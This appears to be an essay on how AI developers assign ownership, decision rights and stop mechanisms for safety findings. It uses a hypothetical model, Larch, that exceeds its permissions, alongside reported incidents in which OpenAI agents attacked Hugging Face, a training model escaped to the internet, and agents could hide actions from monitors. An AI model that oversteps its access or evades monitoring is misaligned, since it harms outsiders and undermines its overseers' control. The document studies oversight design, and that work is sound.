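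### Two charts for assigning roles

Many companies assign roles with a chart called RACI, which lists tasks and gives each person a letter for their role in each one. Responsible people do the work, the Accountable person answers for its completion, Consulted people give their views beforehand, and Informed people hear about it afterwards. Several people can be Responsible for a task, but only one should be Accountable.

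The consultancy Bain & Company devised RAPID, which assigns five roles in making and carrying out a decision. The letters do not follow the order of the steps. One person Recommends a course of action after gathering the facts. Others provide Input, which the recommender should consider but need not follow. A few people may have to Agree before the recommendation goes forward. One person then Decides, and others Perform the decision.

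| Person | RACI, for getting the Larch finding resolved | RAPID, for the decision about Larch's release |
|---|---|---|
| Joan Pruitt, the owner | Accountable | Recommend |
| The engineer who repairs Larch | Responsible | Perform |
| The head of security | Consulted | Input, or Agree if security has a veto |
| The executive who decides | No obvious letter | Decide |
| The customer support manager | Informed | No letter |

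RACI was designed for tasks and has no letter for the person who makes a decision. The company could add a row for the release and make the executive Accountable for it, but then Pruitt and the executive would both be "accountable" for something related to Larch, and colleagues might easily confuse the two. Neither use quite matches accountability in Bovens's sense, because the chart provides no forum for either person to answer to.

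A common mistake in RACI charts is to make several people Accountable for the same task, perhaps to avoid leaving out a senior executive. If Pruitt, the head of security and the product lead are all Accountable for a finding, each can reasonably expect one of the others to call the meeting. The company should treat the finding as having no owner until only one of them is Accountable.

Companies also confuse consultation with consent. The head of security might think that being Consulted gives her a veto, so everybody waits a week for her reply. Or the product lead might write "reviewed with security" in the launch memo even though she told him Larch was not ready. The memo should record both that someone consulted her and what she said.

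RAPID separates Input from Agree, which clears up much of this confusion, but a company can still give too many people an Agree. Each Agree is a veto, so Pruitt could spend the nine days softening her recommendation until five departments accept it. Under OpenAI's reported guidelines for training runs, three senior leaders each have an Agree, and it is not clear whether anyone has a Decide. RAPID also covers carrying out the decision but not checking that the repair worked, so Pruitt needs that duty in writing whichever chart the company uses.

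Both charts come from management practice, and there seems to be little controlled research on whether they improve decisions. They also help only if someone applies them. NASA had clear roles for a Tiger Team, but these did not help the Debris Assessment Team because nobody declared it a Tiger Team. A developer should therefore assign an owner whenever someone records a finding, instead of relying on staff to recognise its category.

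### When a reorganisation removes the owner

OpenAI's Preparedness team studied catastrophic risks from the company's models, including cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and models that copy themselves. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, shortly after the company discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Infobae's Spanish summary of that report, *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), adds that the team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, would stay at OpenAI and work on the implications of AI systems that can improve themselves.

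An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling several outlets, including ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. As Constantin points out, both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are responsible for particular risks. The dispute is about whether the Preparedness team still exists.

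The arrangement could make ownership clearer. Someone who finds that a model is unexpectedly good at designing toxins can go straight to the leader for biology and chemistry, who probably understands the problem better than a general risk team would. But Constantin also observes that no single team now sees all the risks together. The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack would be hard to assign, since it involved hacking, agents working together without permission, and training that may have rewarded them for evading restrictions. The cybersecurity leader and the self-improvement leader might each think it belonged to the other. Jain could decide who owns it, but only if someone brought it to her.

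No public evidence shows that OpenAI lost a finding in the change, but the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a role to the head of preparedness, and it is not publicly clear who now holds that post. Several other people with safety roles have moved too. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere earlier in 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. Achiam and the safety leader Johannes Heidecke had both left by August, according to ETV Bharat. Each of them may have handed over their work carefully, but a company that moves people this often needs a handover procedure that does not depend on the people leaving to remember it.

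NASA's contractors had also just reorganised before Columbia's last flight. In January 2003 Boeing finished moving responsibility for Crater from its engineers in Huntington Beach, California, to its Houston office. Columbia's flight was the first without direct involvement from the California engineers. The Houston engineer who ran the formula was trained but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that he did not consult his more experienced colleagues.

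Before a reorganisation takes effect, the developer should list every open finding and get a new owner to accept each one by name. Until then, the old owner keeps it, even after moving to another job. If the company transferred Pruitt on Tuesday, she would still have to get a decision on Larch by Thursday unless Voss had agreed to take over. The two of them should also talk, because a five-line record will not include everything she has learned. The developer should also update any rules that refer to a post that no longer exists.

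### Would fixed roles slow research?

Researchers may object that this is bureaucracy. Much of their best work starts when someone notices something odd and investigates it without asking whose job it is. If every odd result needs a form and an owner, they may stop reporting odd results.

The research gives this objection some support. Jackson and Schuler found that employees with more written rules had much less role ambiguity (a correlation of −0.49) but only slightly less role conflict (−0.11). Among people with strong professional norms, more rules could even come with more conflict, because the rules conflicted with those norms. Safety researchers are likely to have such norms, so one rule to avoid would be forbidding them to investigate a result until an owner had approved the work.

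Ownership need not restrict research in this way. Pruitt has to get a decision about Larch, but she does not have to tell the evaluator how to study it or stop anyone else from studying it. A researcher can also keep a hunch for a few days without filling in a record, because the company needs one only when the hunch has become a safety finding. Letting researchers draft the rule for when that happens would help. In Jackson and Schuler's analysis, employees who took part in decisions reported less ambiguity (−0.55) and less conflict (−0.37), and a field experiment with hospital nursing staff provides some evidence that taking part was the cause.

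Owners can also have too much to do. Gilboa and colleagues found that overload was weakly related to performance overall, but more strongly among managers than among other staff. A programme manager with forty open findings may be named as the owner of some they have no time to act on. The developer can limit how many findings each person holds, or combine those that need the same decision.

The objectors' best example is Columbia. Page's informal request to Hale was quick, but it failed when Ham looked for an official need for the pictures and found none. The day after Ham stopped it, a NASA official told the military that the agency needed to make sure future requests came through official channels. A developer could make the same mistake by rejecting any finding that arrives without a completed record. A manager who receives a safety request with no owner should find an owner before refusing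 it.

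## Choosing who may decide

Joan Pruitt's record about Larch sets a deadline of Thursday at noon but does not name a decision-maker. The developer could give the decision to the safety team, to the product lead who runs the project, to an executive who hears the safety team's advice, or to a committee of the board. OpenAI uses versions of three of these. Its chief executive decides on releases after hearing advice, its head of safety is reportedly one of the people who can veto a training run, and a board committee can halt a release. Economists have studied who should hold decision rights for decades, mostly with shareholders and factories in mind.

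### Four steps in a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing what to do), ratification (choosing which proposal to carry out), implementation (carrying it out), and monitoring (measuring how the people involved did and rewarding them accordingly). The paper groups initiation and implementation as decision management, and ratification and monitoring as decision control. The same people usually handle both initiation and implementation because they know the work.

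Managers in a large company spend other people's money, so a manager who could approve his own proposals might favour projects that suit him. Fama and Jensen argue that such companies last partly because nobody in them has exclusive rights to both manage and control the same decision. Similarly, accountants don't let the clerk who sends out bills record customers' payments. A small firm can do without this separation of duties if its owner makes all the decisions, since she bears the losses from her own mistakes.

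The product lead proposed Larch's release and would carry it out, so if he also ruled on the finding, he would be approving his own plan. The safety team has a milder version of the same problem, because Pruitt will recommend a course of action and should not then approve it. If the decision goes to the safety team, the head of the team should make it.

Fama and Jensen report that corporations, large partnerships, mutual funds and charities all separate the steps in roughly this way, and they infer that the separation helps them survive. In their account, an organisation survives by delivering what customers want at the lowest price while covering its costs, which a company could do very well while pushing harm onto strangers. But their reason for separating the steps applies strongly to AI developers. If Larch broke into a hospital's payroll system, the executives who released it would bear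 only a small part of the damage, and so would the shareholders whom Fama and Jensen wanted to protect.

### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, Jensen and Meckling (1992) ask who in a company has the knowledge needed for a decision. They distinguish general knowledge, which is easy to pass on, from specific knowledge, which is hard to pass on. Pruitt can tell anyone that Larch misused a password in 2% of runs, which is general knowledge. An example of specific knowledge is the evaluator's sense, after months of writing office tasks, of which ones resemble a customer's real work. They count knowledge as transferred only when the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so sending an executive a 90-page evaluation report may transfer very little.

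A company can either pass knowledge to the person who makes a decision or move the decision to someone who already has the knowledge. Jensen and Meckling describe a tradeoff in moving a decision right down from the chief executive. Poor information does less damage because people further down know more about the matter, but conflicting aims do more because those people also have goals of their own. The right belongs at the level where moving it one more step down would lose as much through conflicting aims as it would gain through better information. Even at that level, the company will still make some bad decisions of both kinds.

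Even with better reporting, some authority should stay with the people who see something odd. After OpenAI's July attack, it was obvious that one sentence about the agents' message board would have helped the leaders handling the incident. But Jensen and Meckling explain that to send only the crucial fact, somebody has to know in advance that it will be crucial. Otherwise the team has to send everything odd it has seen, and the leaders have to read it all.

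Senior people have specific knowledge too. A chief executive may know what the company has told regulators, or how a delay would affect a contract that the product lead has never heard of. Nobody at the developer knows everything needed for a good decision about Larch: what the evaluator understands about the four runs, what the product lead understands about how customers will use the model, and some idea of how much a break-in would hurt people outside the company.

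Jensen and Meckling also assume that conflicting aims cause no loss when the chief executive decides, because they measure every decision against the chief executive's aims. That is reasonable for a question such as where to buy cookie dough, but with a safety finding, the chief executive's own aims may be the problem. If decisions were measured against the public's interest instead, conflicting aims would cause some loss even when the chief executive decided, and that loss might shrink if the right to decide moved down to a team that was not responsible for a launch.

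### A model of real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the trade-off mathematically. A superior, here the company's leadership, and a subordinate, here the safety team, must choose one of several projects, here the possible responses to a finding. At first neither side knows what any response would lead to. Each investigates and learns either everything or nothing. At least one response is so bad that a side that has learned nothing would rather do nothing than pick at random.

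| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| B | What leadership gains if the company takes the response that leadership likes best | 1 |
| E | The chance that leadership learns what the responses would lead to | 0.3 |
| e | The chance that the safety team learns this | 0.8 at first |
| α | The share of B that leadership gets, on average, if the company takes the response that the team likes best | 0.6 |

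An α of 1 would mean that the team's favourite response is always as good for leadership as leadership's own favourite. In the simplest version of the model, α is the chance that the team and leadership have the same favourite, and leadership gains nothing from the team's favourite when the two favourites differ.

Suppose leadership has the decision right. With probability E it learns the facts, takes its favourite response and gains B. With probability 1−E it does not. In that case the team may still know the facts, with probability e, and recommend its own favourite. Leadership approves the recommendation, because an average gain of α·B is better than nothing. If neither side knows the facts, the company does nothing and leadership gains zero. Adding these up gives leadership's expected payoff:

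E·B + (1−E)·e·α·B

Now suppose the team has the right and leadership cannot overrule it. With probability e the team learns the facts and takes its own favourite, which gives leadership α·B on average. With probability 1−e it does not. If leadership does know the facts, with probability E, it suggests its favourite and the team accepts. The payoff becomes:

e·α·B + (1−e)·E·B

With the values in the table, leadership does better by keeping the decision than by delegating it. Keeping it gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.636, while delegating it gives 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54.

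Subtracting the second formula from the first leaves E·e·(1−α)·B, which is 0.096 here. Who has the right to decide changes what the company does only when both sides know the facts, which happens 24% of the time.

Leadership has all the formal authority in the first arrangement, but the team's recommendation decides the outcome when the team has learned the facts and leadership has not, which happens 56% of the time. Aghion and Tirole call this real authority. A head of safety who can only advise may therefore decide more than the organisation chart shows, if executives are too busy to learn the facts themselves and hers is the advice they receive.

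The comparison so far assumes that the team puts in the same effort under both arrangements. But the team has less reason to investigate if leadership can overrule it, because its work then affects the outcome only when leadership hasn't found out the facts for itself. An evaluator who expects to be overruled may not trace the cause of four bad runs. If this expectation cuts e from 0.8 to 0.4, leadership control gives 0.468, and delegation is better.

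| What each side learns | Leadership decides | Team decides |
|---|---|---|
| The team learns the facts 80% of the time under either arrangement | 0.636 | 0.54 |
| The team learns them 40% of the time if leadership can overrule it, and 80% if not | 0.468 | 0.54 |
| The same, but leadership learns the facts 70% of the time instead of 30% | 0.772 | 0.62 |

When leadership is informed 30% of the time, the break-even value of e is about 0.57. The last row shows that leadership should keep the decision when it understands the matter well, even if the team loses motivation.

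The fall to 0.4 is an assumption. Aghion and Tirole prove that the team works harder when it has the right to decide, but how much harder depends on the people. Many safety researchers care about the answer for its own sake and would keep investigating after losing an argument, at least for a while. The full model also subtracts the cost of leadership's investigations, and leadership investigates less after it has delegated. Including this would not reverse the result in the second row, because delegation would give 0.48 even if leadership stopped investigating altogether.

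The prospect of being overruled can also discourage a team from reporting. Suppose an evaluator has an early hint that would help executives work out the rest. In the model, a team whose aims are far from leadership's does better by withholding the hint, because better-informed executives will overrule it more often. A team that has the decision right can share the hint safely. When the two sides have similar aims, the result can reverse, and the team may report more if leadership decides. Executives who want to hear bad news early therefore have a practical reason to show that they share the safety team's aims.

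Aghion and Tirole show that a superior who is overloaded or short of time tends to approve whatever she has been sent. A developer that releases models every few months should expect this to happen often. If the product lead writes the launch memo and attaches Pruitt's finding as an appendix, a hurried executive who signs it gives real authority to the product lead. The company can change that without altering anyone's formal rights by having Pruitt give her recommendation directly to the executive.

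The model's largest limit for this purpose is that it counts leadership's payoff but not harm to outsiders, so an executive could apply it correctly and still choose the wrong decision-maker. Aghion and Tirole mention third parties only when they discuss who should be liable for damages. Suppose that, when both sides know the facts, leadership's preferred response does outsiders D more harm on average than the team's would. Counting leadership and outsiders together, the advantage of leadership control at equal effort is E·e·((1−α)·B − D). With the numbers above, the team should decide whenever D is more than 0.4, even if being overruled has no effect on how hard it works.

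Doing nothing is also harmless in the model, with a payoff of zero. But if nobody acts on Larch, the company releases it on Wednesday with the fault.

*Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* deals with decisions that leave other people in the same organisation worse off, and concludes that control should go to whoever has the most at stake. For the most serious safety findings that would be the public, which takes no part in the company's decisions. Someone inside the company has to represent the public, and a safety team or a board committee seems better suited to this than the person responsible for meeting the launch date.

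### Authority that a superior can take back

The second formula works only if leadership cannot overrule the team. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that this is never quite true inside a company. The boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top whatever the job description says. A chief executive who lets a head of safety decide can therefore take that authority back.

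A loan of authority can still work. Baker and colleagues describe it as a relational contract, an informal promise that both sides keep because their future dealings are worth more than the gain from breaking it. An executive's knowledge therefore affects her temptation to break the promise, as well as the quality of the decision. If she has studied a finding and can see that the team's choice will lose the company a large contract, she has a reason to overrule the team that she probably wouldn't have if she had never looked into it.

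The numbers above give a rough idea of how strong such a promise is. In the simplest version of the model, leadership gains 1 by overruling the team in a disagreement. If the team then becomes discouraged, leadership's payoff on each later finding drops from 0.54 to 0.468, a loss of 0.072. Leadership would need to expect about 14 more findings for these losses to outweigh the gain from breaking its promise, and more if it values future payoffs less than present ones. If the disputed launch were worth five times as much as the usual one, leadership would need to expect about 70.

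The promise is therefore weakest when the stakes are highest. Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result by a different argument, suggesting that a patient superior may build a reputation for overruling subordinates only in important matters. This would be good management in most businesses, but it would mean that a safety veto held for minor updates and not for the flagship model.

To make the grant credible, the company has to make it hard to take back. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation and compare it to a presidency, which a legislature can end only by impeachment. The company can, for example, require the board's consent before anyone dismisses the head of safety or changes her powers. Fama and Jensen expect something like this to protect senior managers who bring information to the board, since their colleagues might otherwise retaliate. The company can also promise to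 publish every override, so that each one would embarrass it somewhat.

Funding is harder to protect. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to NASA, which has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check any software whose failure could kill astronauts. They would go further and give the power to stop to someone who does not report to the chief executive and is paid from a fund that several developers contribute to. They suggest asking who can fire this person and who pays her pension. For a head of safety at a frontier developer today, the answers would usually be the chief executive and the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues also warn that a company can keep the power in place but define the events that trigger it so narrowly that none ever happens.

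A written policy is a weak protection if the company can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A contract with an outsider, such as OpenAI's memorandum with California, is stronger. A veto should still be revocable, because its holder may turn out to be careless or incompetent. The company needs to be able to replace that person, but only through a slow process that others can observe.

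### Should the safety team have a veto?

Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn whether it is ready, and a single "no-go" stops the countdown. The engineer who says it does not have to persuade the launch director. A safety veto would likewise let the head of safety stop a release without having to persuade the executives. She has no release date to meet, and her staff understand the tests better than the executives do. If Aghion and Tirole are right, the team would also investigate harder and report signs of a problem sooner. Product leads would probably consult the team earlier, since changing a design early is less disruptive than having a release blocked later.

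Opponents can reply that a launch controller looks after one system on a rocket that everybody wants to fly, whereas a safety team may be judging whether a product should exist in its present form. That requires weighing benefits the team does not study. Suppose Larch is better than the current model at refusing to write malicious software, but worse at respecting permissions. Withholding Larch would leave customers with a model that is more willing to write malicious software, and a team whose job is to look for harm in new models may not count that harm.

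The team also has reasons to be too cautious. If it approves Larch and Larch breaks into a payroll system, everyone will ask who approved it, but nobody will ever know if it blocks a model that would have been harmless. An honest head of safety who responds to these pressures will block more models than she should, and each unnecessary block harms the company. Executives are tempted to approve too much, because the company gets the profit from a launch while much of the harm may fall on others. Both sides' judgement is probably skewed, so the case for a veto depends on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly releasing a model that might help somebody make a biological weapon is far worse than wrongly delaying it, but the same probably isn't true of a model that is sometimes rude.

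The strongest objection to giving the safety team a veto may be that it damages trust. Product staff who see the team as a barrier may stop inviting evaluators to early meetings, or describe a new model as a small update that needs no review, leaving the team with few decisions to veto. Executives may also pay less attention to safety, since leadership in Aghion and Tirole's model investigates less once it has delegated. A product lead can come to treat the absence of a veto as proof that a model is safe. A team that can only advise has to persuade people, which is slow and often humiliating, but makes them think about the finding.

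Each added veto stops more dangerous training runs but also blocks more sound ones. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly block 5% of sound runs and miss 30% of dangerous ones. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will block about 14% of the sound runs and let through fewer than 3% of the dangerous ones. That might be a very good trade-off. But reviewers who read the same safety case will tend to miss the same things, so more dangerous runs would get through than this estimate suggests. Aghion and Tirole add that people with conflicting aims have more reason to investigate for themselves when they share authority, because they can't rely on one another's recommendations. If they decide by discussion instead of by veto, their subordinates may be able to play them off against each other.

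No one has compared developers that have a safety veto with similar developers that do not. Real authority is hard to measure even inside one company. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but they note that the count will be too low if people stop making proposals they expect to lose. An executive who has never overruled the safety team may therefore have followed its advice every time or discouraged it from making proposals.

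On balance, the arguments favour giving the head of safety a veto over a few defined dangers and an advisory role on everything else. She should be able to block a model that has crossed a severe threshold, or one whose main safeguard has failed a test, because her team knows most about these matters and a wrong release could do great harm. She should not be able to block a model because she thinks it is a bad product. The board committee should be able to lift her veto in writing, so that the veto is hard to reverse but not absolute.

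### Who should decide about Larch

Pruitt has asked for a decision on whether to release Larch as planned, release it without the ability to act in other systems, or wait for a repair.

| Who decides | What they know | What they may want | Main weakness for Larch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety team | How Larch failed, and how far to trust the test | To avoid blame for a break-in | Little knowledge of what a delay would cost customers |
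| The product lead | What customers need, and how to turn the feature off | To release Larch on Wednesday | He would be ratifying his own plan |
| An executive, on safety advice | A little about everything | To please customers and avoid a scandal | With three days to decide, he may sign whatever he is sent |
| A board committee | Mostly what others tell it | To protect the company's mission or its owners | It may not meet before Thursday |

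The product lead is the easiest to rule out, because he is the only one who has already promised customers a release date. He should still write down what customers would lose under each option, since he has useful knowledge.

The board committee is the most independent, at least on paper, and the least informed. Its members would have to learn about password handling from the people whose judgement they were meant to check. Fama and Jensen see a board as the company's top court of appeal, which should draw on what lower-level managers know about the people above them. That role is better suited to reviewing disputed decisions than to making them in the first place. The committee should make the first decision only when the stakes justify calling a special meeting, for example if Larch had helped testers to design a toxin.

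That leaves the safety team and an executive. The developer in this example gives the decision to Peter Haldane, its chief operating officer, who is responsible for overall revenue but did not propose this release. Pruitt sends him her recommendation directly, with the product lead's estimate of costs attached. Haldane may not release Larch with the ability to act in other systems unless the head of safety agrees, but he may decide on his own to release it without that ability or to wait for a repair.

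Dividing the decision this way lets each of them decide what they understand best. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* supports dividing control, but only if the decisions are reasonably separate. If customers are buying Larch mainly to draft reports, they could do without the missing feature for a month. If they are buying it to run their payroll systems, a release without the feature would be worthless, and the head of safety's narrow veto would in effect be a veto over the whole launch. Haldane should find out which is true before he agrees to the division.

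Haldane could still pressure her to agree. She reports to the chief executive, an old friend of Haldane's, and her annual bonus depends partly on the company's revenue. The developer can remove the link to revenue before Thursday, but requiring the board's consent for her dismissal will take longer. Until that requirement is in place, the chief executive could dismiss her for using her veto over Larch.

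Pruitt adds a line to the record, "Decision-maker: Peter Haldane; the head of safety must agree to any release with the ability to act in other systems." The product lead still has choices to make afterwards, such as how to turn the feature off and what to tell customers. He would also be the right person to decide about a smaller finding, such as Larch putting the wrong date on meeting invitations, because he would know the most about it, could reverse a mistake the same day, and would hear the complaints himself.

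## Setting stops, deadlines and defaults

Peter Haldane might be on a plane at noon on Thursday, or he might find Pruitt's recommendation difficult and put it off until after the weekend. Larch would then go out on Wednesday with its fault, because the release is already scheduled and only a decision can stop it. A developer can guard against this in four ways.

| Device | How it works | What happens if nobody acts |
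|---|---|---|
| Threshold fixed in advance | The company names a test result that stops the activity | The activity stops, provided somebody has run the test and reported the result |
| Stop that anyone may trigger | Any member of staff may halt the work first and explain afterwards | The activity continues |
| Required sign-off | A named person has to approve the activity before it starts | The activity does not start |
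| Deadline with a default | The company settles beforehand what follows if the deadline passes | The default takes effect |

If a company has only the stop, work goes ahead when nobody objects. The company still needs the stop for dangers that nobody thought to write a rule about.

Of these devices, developers have published most about thresholds. In 2023 the UK government advised them to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards were missing. Thresholds are harder to apply when a result is close to the line. Suppose Larch's developer had ruled that it would not release a model that exceeded its permissions in more than 1% of test runs. Larch did so in 2%, but with an interval of 0.5% to 5%, so the product lead could argue that the true rate might be acceptable. The rule has to specify whether the measured rate or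 the top of the interval must be under 1%, and who declares the result. OpenAI took the cautious approach in August, when it tightened controls on Astra because it could not rule out the Critical level.

### Toyota's cord

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who cannot fit a part or notices a scratched door pulls a cord above the line or, in some plants now, presses a button. A board called an andon lights up to show which workstation needs help, and a team leader comes over while the line keeps moving. If they solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the station, usually within about a minute, the leader pulls the cord again and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise that section of the line halts, while the rest of the factory keeps working on a few cars queued between sections.

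The cord combines a stop with a deadline and a default. A worker can pull it without being sure that anything is seriously wrong, because a pull is a request for help. The line then stops unless the leader intervenes before the deadline, so she doesn't need the courage to stop it herself. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant reports that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line.

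Managers have to want workers to pull the cord. In *The Toyota Way* (2004), Jeffrey Liker describes how Russ Scaffede, who had come to the Kentucky plant from General Motors, was proud that his engine department had never shut down assembly. Fujio Cho, the plant's president, told him that every factory has problems, so Scaffede must be hiding his.

The best-known evidence for the system comes from a factory in Fremont, California, that General Motors closed and then reopened with Toyota in 1984. John Shook, who worked on the venture for Toyota, wrote in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that the factory's quality went from the worst at General Motors to the best in about a year, with largely the same workers. Toyota also changed training, teams and job security, so nobody can say how much the cord contributed. A cord does not reveal faults in a car's design either. Toyota recalled millions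 of cars in 2009 and 2010 over accelerator pedals that stuck or caught on floor mats, and in 2014 it paid $1.2 billion to settle a US criminal case about misleading customers.

### Why people with the right to stop keep working

Many oil companies and builders give every worker the right to stop a dangerous job, but without Toyota's one-minute time limit or a helper who responds immediately. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this right in April 2010, when an explosion killed eleven of them. Weeks earlier, a consultancy had interviewed workers on behalf of the rig's owner, Transocean. The New York Times obtained the results and reported that only about half of those interviewed felt they could report risky actions without reprisal.

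People also keep working for practical reasons, not just out of fear. A 2018 study in *Safety Science* by Weber, MacGregor, Provan and Rae, on what helps and hinders people in stopping work, takes its title from a common complaint: "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done." On a site where something is always slightly wrong, a worker who stopped for every problem would never finish, so he learns to adjust and carry on. Because this habit is sensible most of the time, it is hard to notice when he should stop.

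People may also wait for someone better qualified. In March 2018, engineers and contractors met to discuss growing cracks in a new footbridge at Florida International University in Miami. The bridge's designers told the meeting there was no safety concern, and the road underneath stayed open. A few hours later the bridge fell onto the road, killing six people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) faulted five organisations for not stopping the work and closing the road. The others could assume that the designers knew best, although the designers also had the most to lose by admitting a mistake.

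An evaluator who halts a colleague's training run will cost the company money, may be wrong, and understands the run less well than the colleague does. A developer can make her first step smaller by copying Toyota's sequence. She presses a button that summons somebody competent, and the run pauses after ten minutes unless that person clears it. The developer should also praise her when the alarm turns out to be false. If nobody has pressed the button for six months, Cho's remark to Scaffede probably applies.

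### The signature on a batch of medicine

In a medicine factory, a finished batch stays in quarantine until somebody approves it, even if everyone forgets about it.

American rules require each drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject every batch, along with its ingredients, containers and labels. The unit reviews the production records before release, and the manufacturer must investigate any unexplained discrepancy. In the European Union, an individual called the Qualified Person holds this authority, and she normally needs a degree in pharmacy or a related science and two years' practical experience. She certifies in a register that the manufacturer made and checked each batch as the law and the product's licence require. A sales director cannot sign in her place, and national authorities can suspend her if she neglects her duties.

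The person who may refuse a company's product usually works for that company, and Rosenbacke and colleagues would be concerned that it pays her pension. But she has two protections that a head of safety at an AI developer lacks: she has a professional standing to lose, and a chief executive who overruled her would be breaking the law.

These checks do stop bad batches. In March 2021 Johnson & Johnson announced that its quality control had caught a faulty batch of vaccine ingredient, enough for up to 15 million doses, at a contractor's factory in Baltimore. But in 2007 and 2008, the checks failed to stop American patients from receiving heparin, a blood thinner, that contained a cheap substitute for the real drug. The US Food and Drug Administration linked it to dozens of deaths. The people who released those batches had followed the procedure, but the standard tests could not tell the substitute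 from the real drug.

Refusing a batch can also hurt patients, because someone who needs a cancer drug this month may be worse off without it than with a slightly imperfect version. The agency reported in 2019 that 62% of drugs that had recently gone into shortage did so after manufacturing or quality problems.

An AI developer could easily copy the mechanism by having its release software block any model that lacks the required approvals. The standard is harder to copy, because a Qualified Person compares each batch with a specification that a regulator has already accepted, whereas a head of safety has to judge a model unlike any before it. Honest people might disagree about that judgment. A signature at release also comes too late to prevent harm a model does during testing. OpenAI's requirement that an approved safety case accompany each research job running agents may therefore matter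 more than its sign-off on releases.

### Thirty minutes at OpenAI

OpenAI's rule for urgent alerts is closer to Toyota's cord. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes software that inspects a model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams receive a page. If they can't prove the alert false within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

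Under this rule, doubt leads to a pause. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, on-call staff had let an evaluation continue because they were unsure. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers training and evaluations that involve tools. It also covers all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it covers, and OpenAI will not pass this cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

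OpenAI expects three teams to carry out the pause, but it has not published which of them gives the order. An incident on 20 September shows how this can matter. A model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a responder began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Somebody shut the run down by hand about two and a half hours later.

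The monitoring technology detected the problem, and the people on duty were quick. Most of the delay came afterwards, while a responder looked at a genuine alert and the staff did not know whether to stop the run.

The automatic pause in OpenAI's later training guidelines might not have helped, because it takes effect only if nobody acknowledges the alert, and a reviewer had acknowledged it. Acknowledging an alert shows only that someone has seen it, so the countdown to the pause should continue until a person with authority either clears the alert and gives a reason, or orders the stop.

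Control Room, the service that authorises OpenAI's research jobs, deals with the mechanical part of the failure, because a stopped job gets no more output even if the researcher's own code does not respond to the stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that output stops within 35 seconds, and that it also stops if the service itself fails. Raj calls this approach "fail-closed", and it is also the default for the quarantined batch.

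CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something has decided to intervene. A faster switch would have saved little time in September while responders were still unsure whether to use it.

### Who may give the order, and who may restart

ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) reports that the order to Control Room can come from "a person or monitoring system", but does not specify which people. It makes sense to let a large group order a stop, since a mistaken stop of half an hour does little damage, but restarting needs a smaller group. American offshore oil rules, which regulators tightened in 2013, let anyone stop work that creates an imminent danger. Only the person with ultimate authority on the installation may resume it, after determining that the danger has passed,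 and that decision must be recorded in writing.

OpenAI has used a looser rule for small stops. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that could pause a session during OpenAI's internal use of a model built for long tasks and ask the user to look more closely. The user could continue if the monitor had been wrong. This is reasonable for one person's session, because the user knows what the model was supposed to be doing. If the same rule applied to a large training run, the researcher who most wants the result could clear the alert. OpenAI was stricter about the model as a whole, restoring limited access only after it had built new tests and better monitoring.

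After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of its own AI agents try to break out of the research environment, and that they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet. The company made repairs and restarted on 1 October. The published accounts do not identify who approved the restart.

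Those tests were much more thorough than the narrow repair in July, but OpenAI ran them on itself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its working safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

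The safest time to write the conditions for a restart is the day of the stop, before people become impatient. The developer should name someone other than the project's leader to decide whether the work has met those conditions. That person should see both the original finding and the test of the repair.

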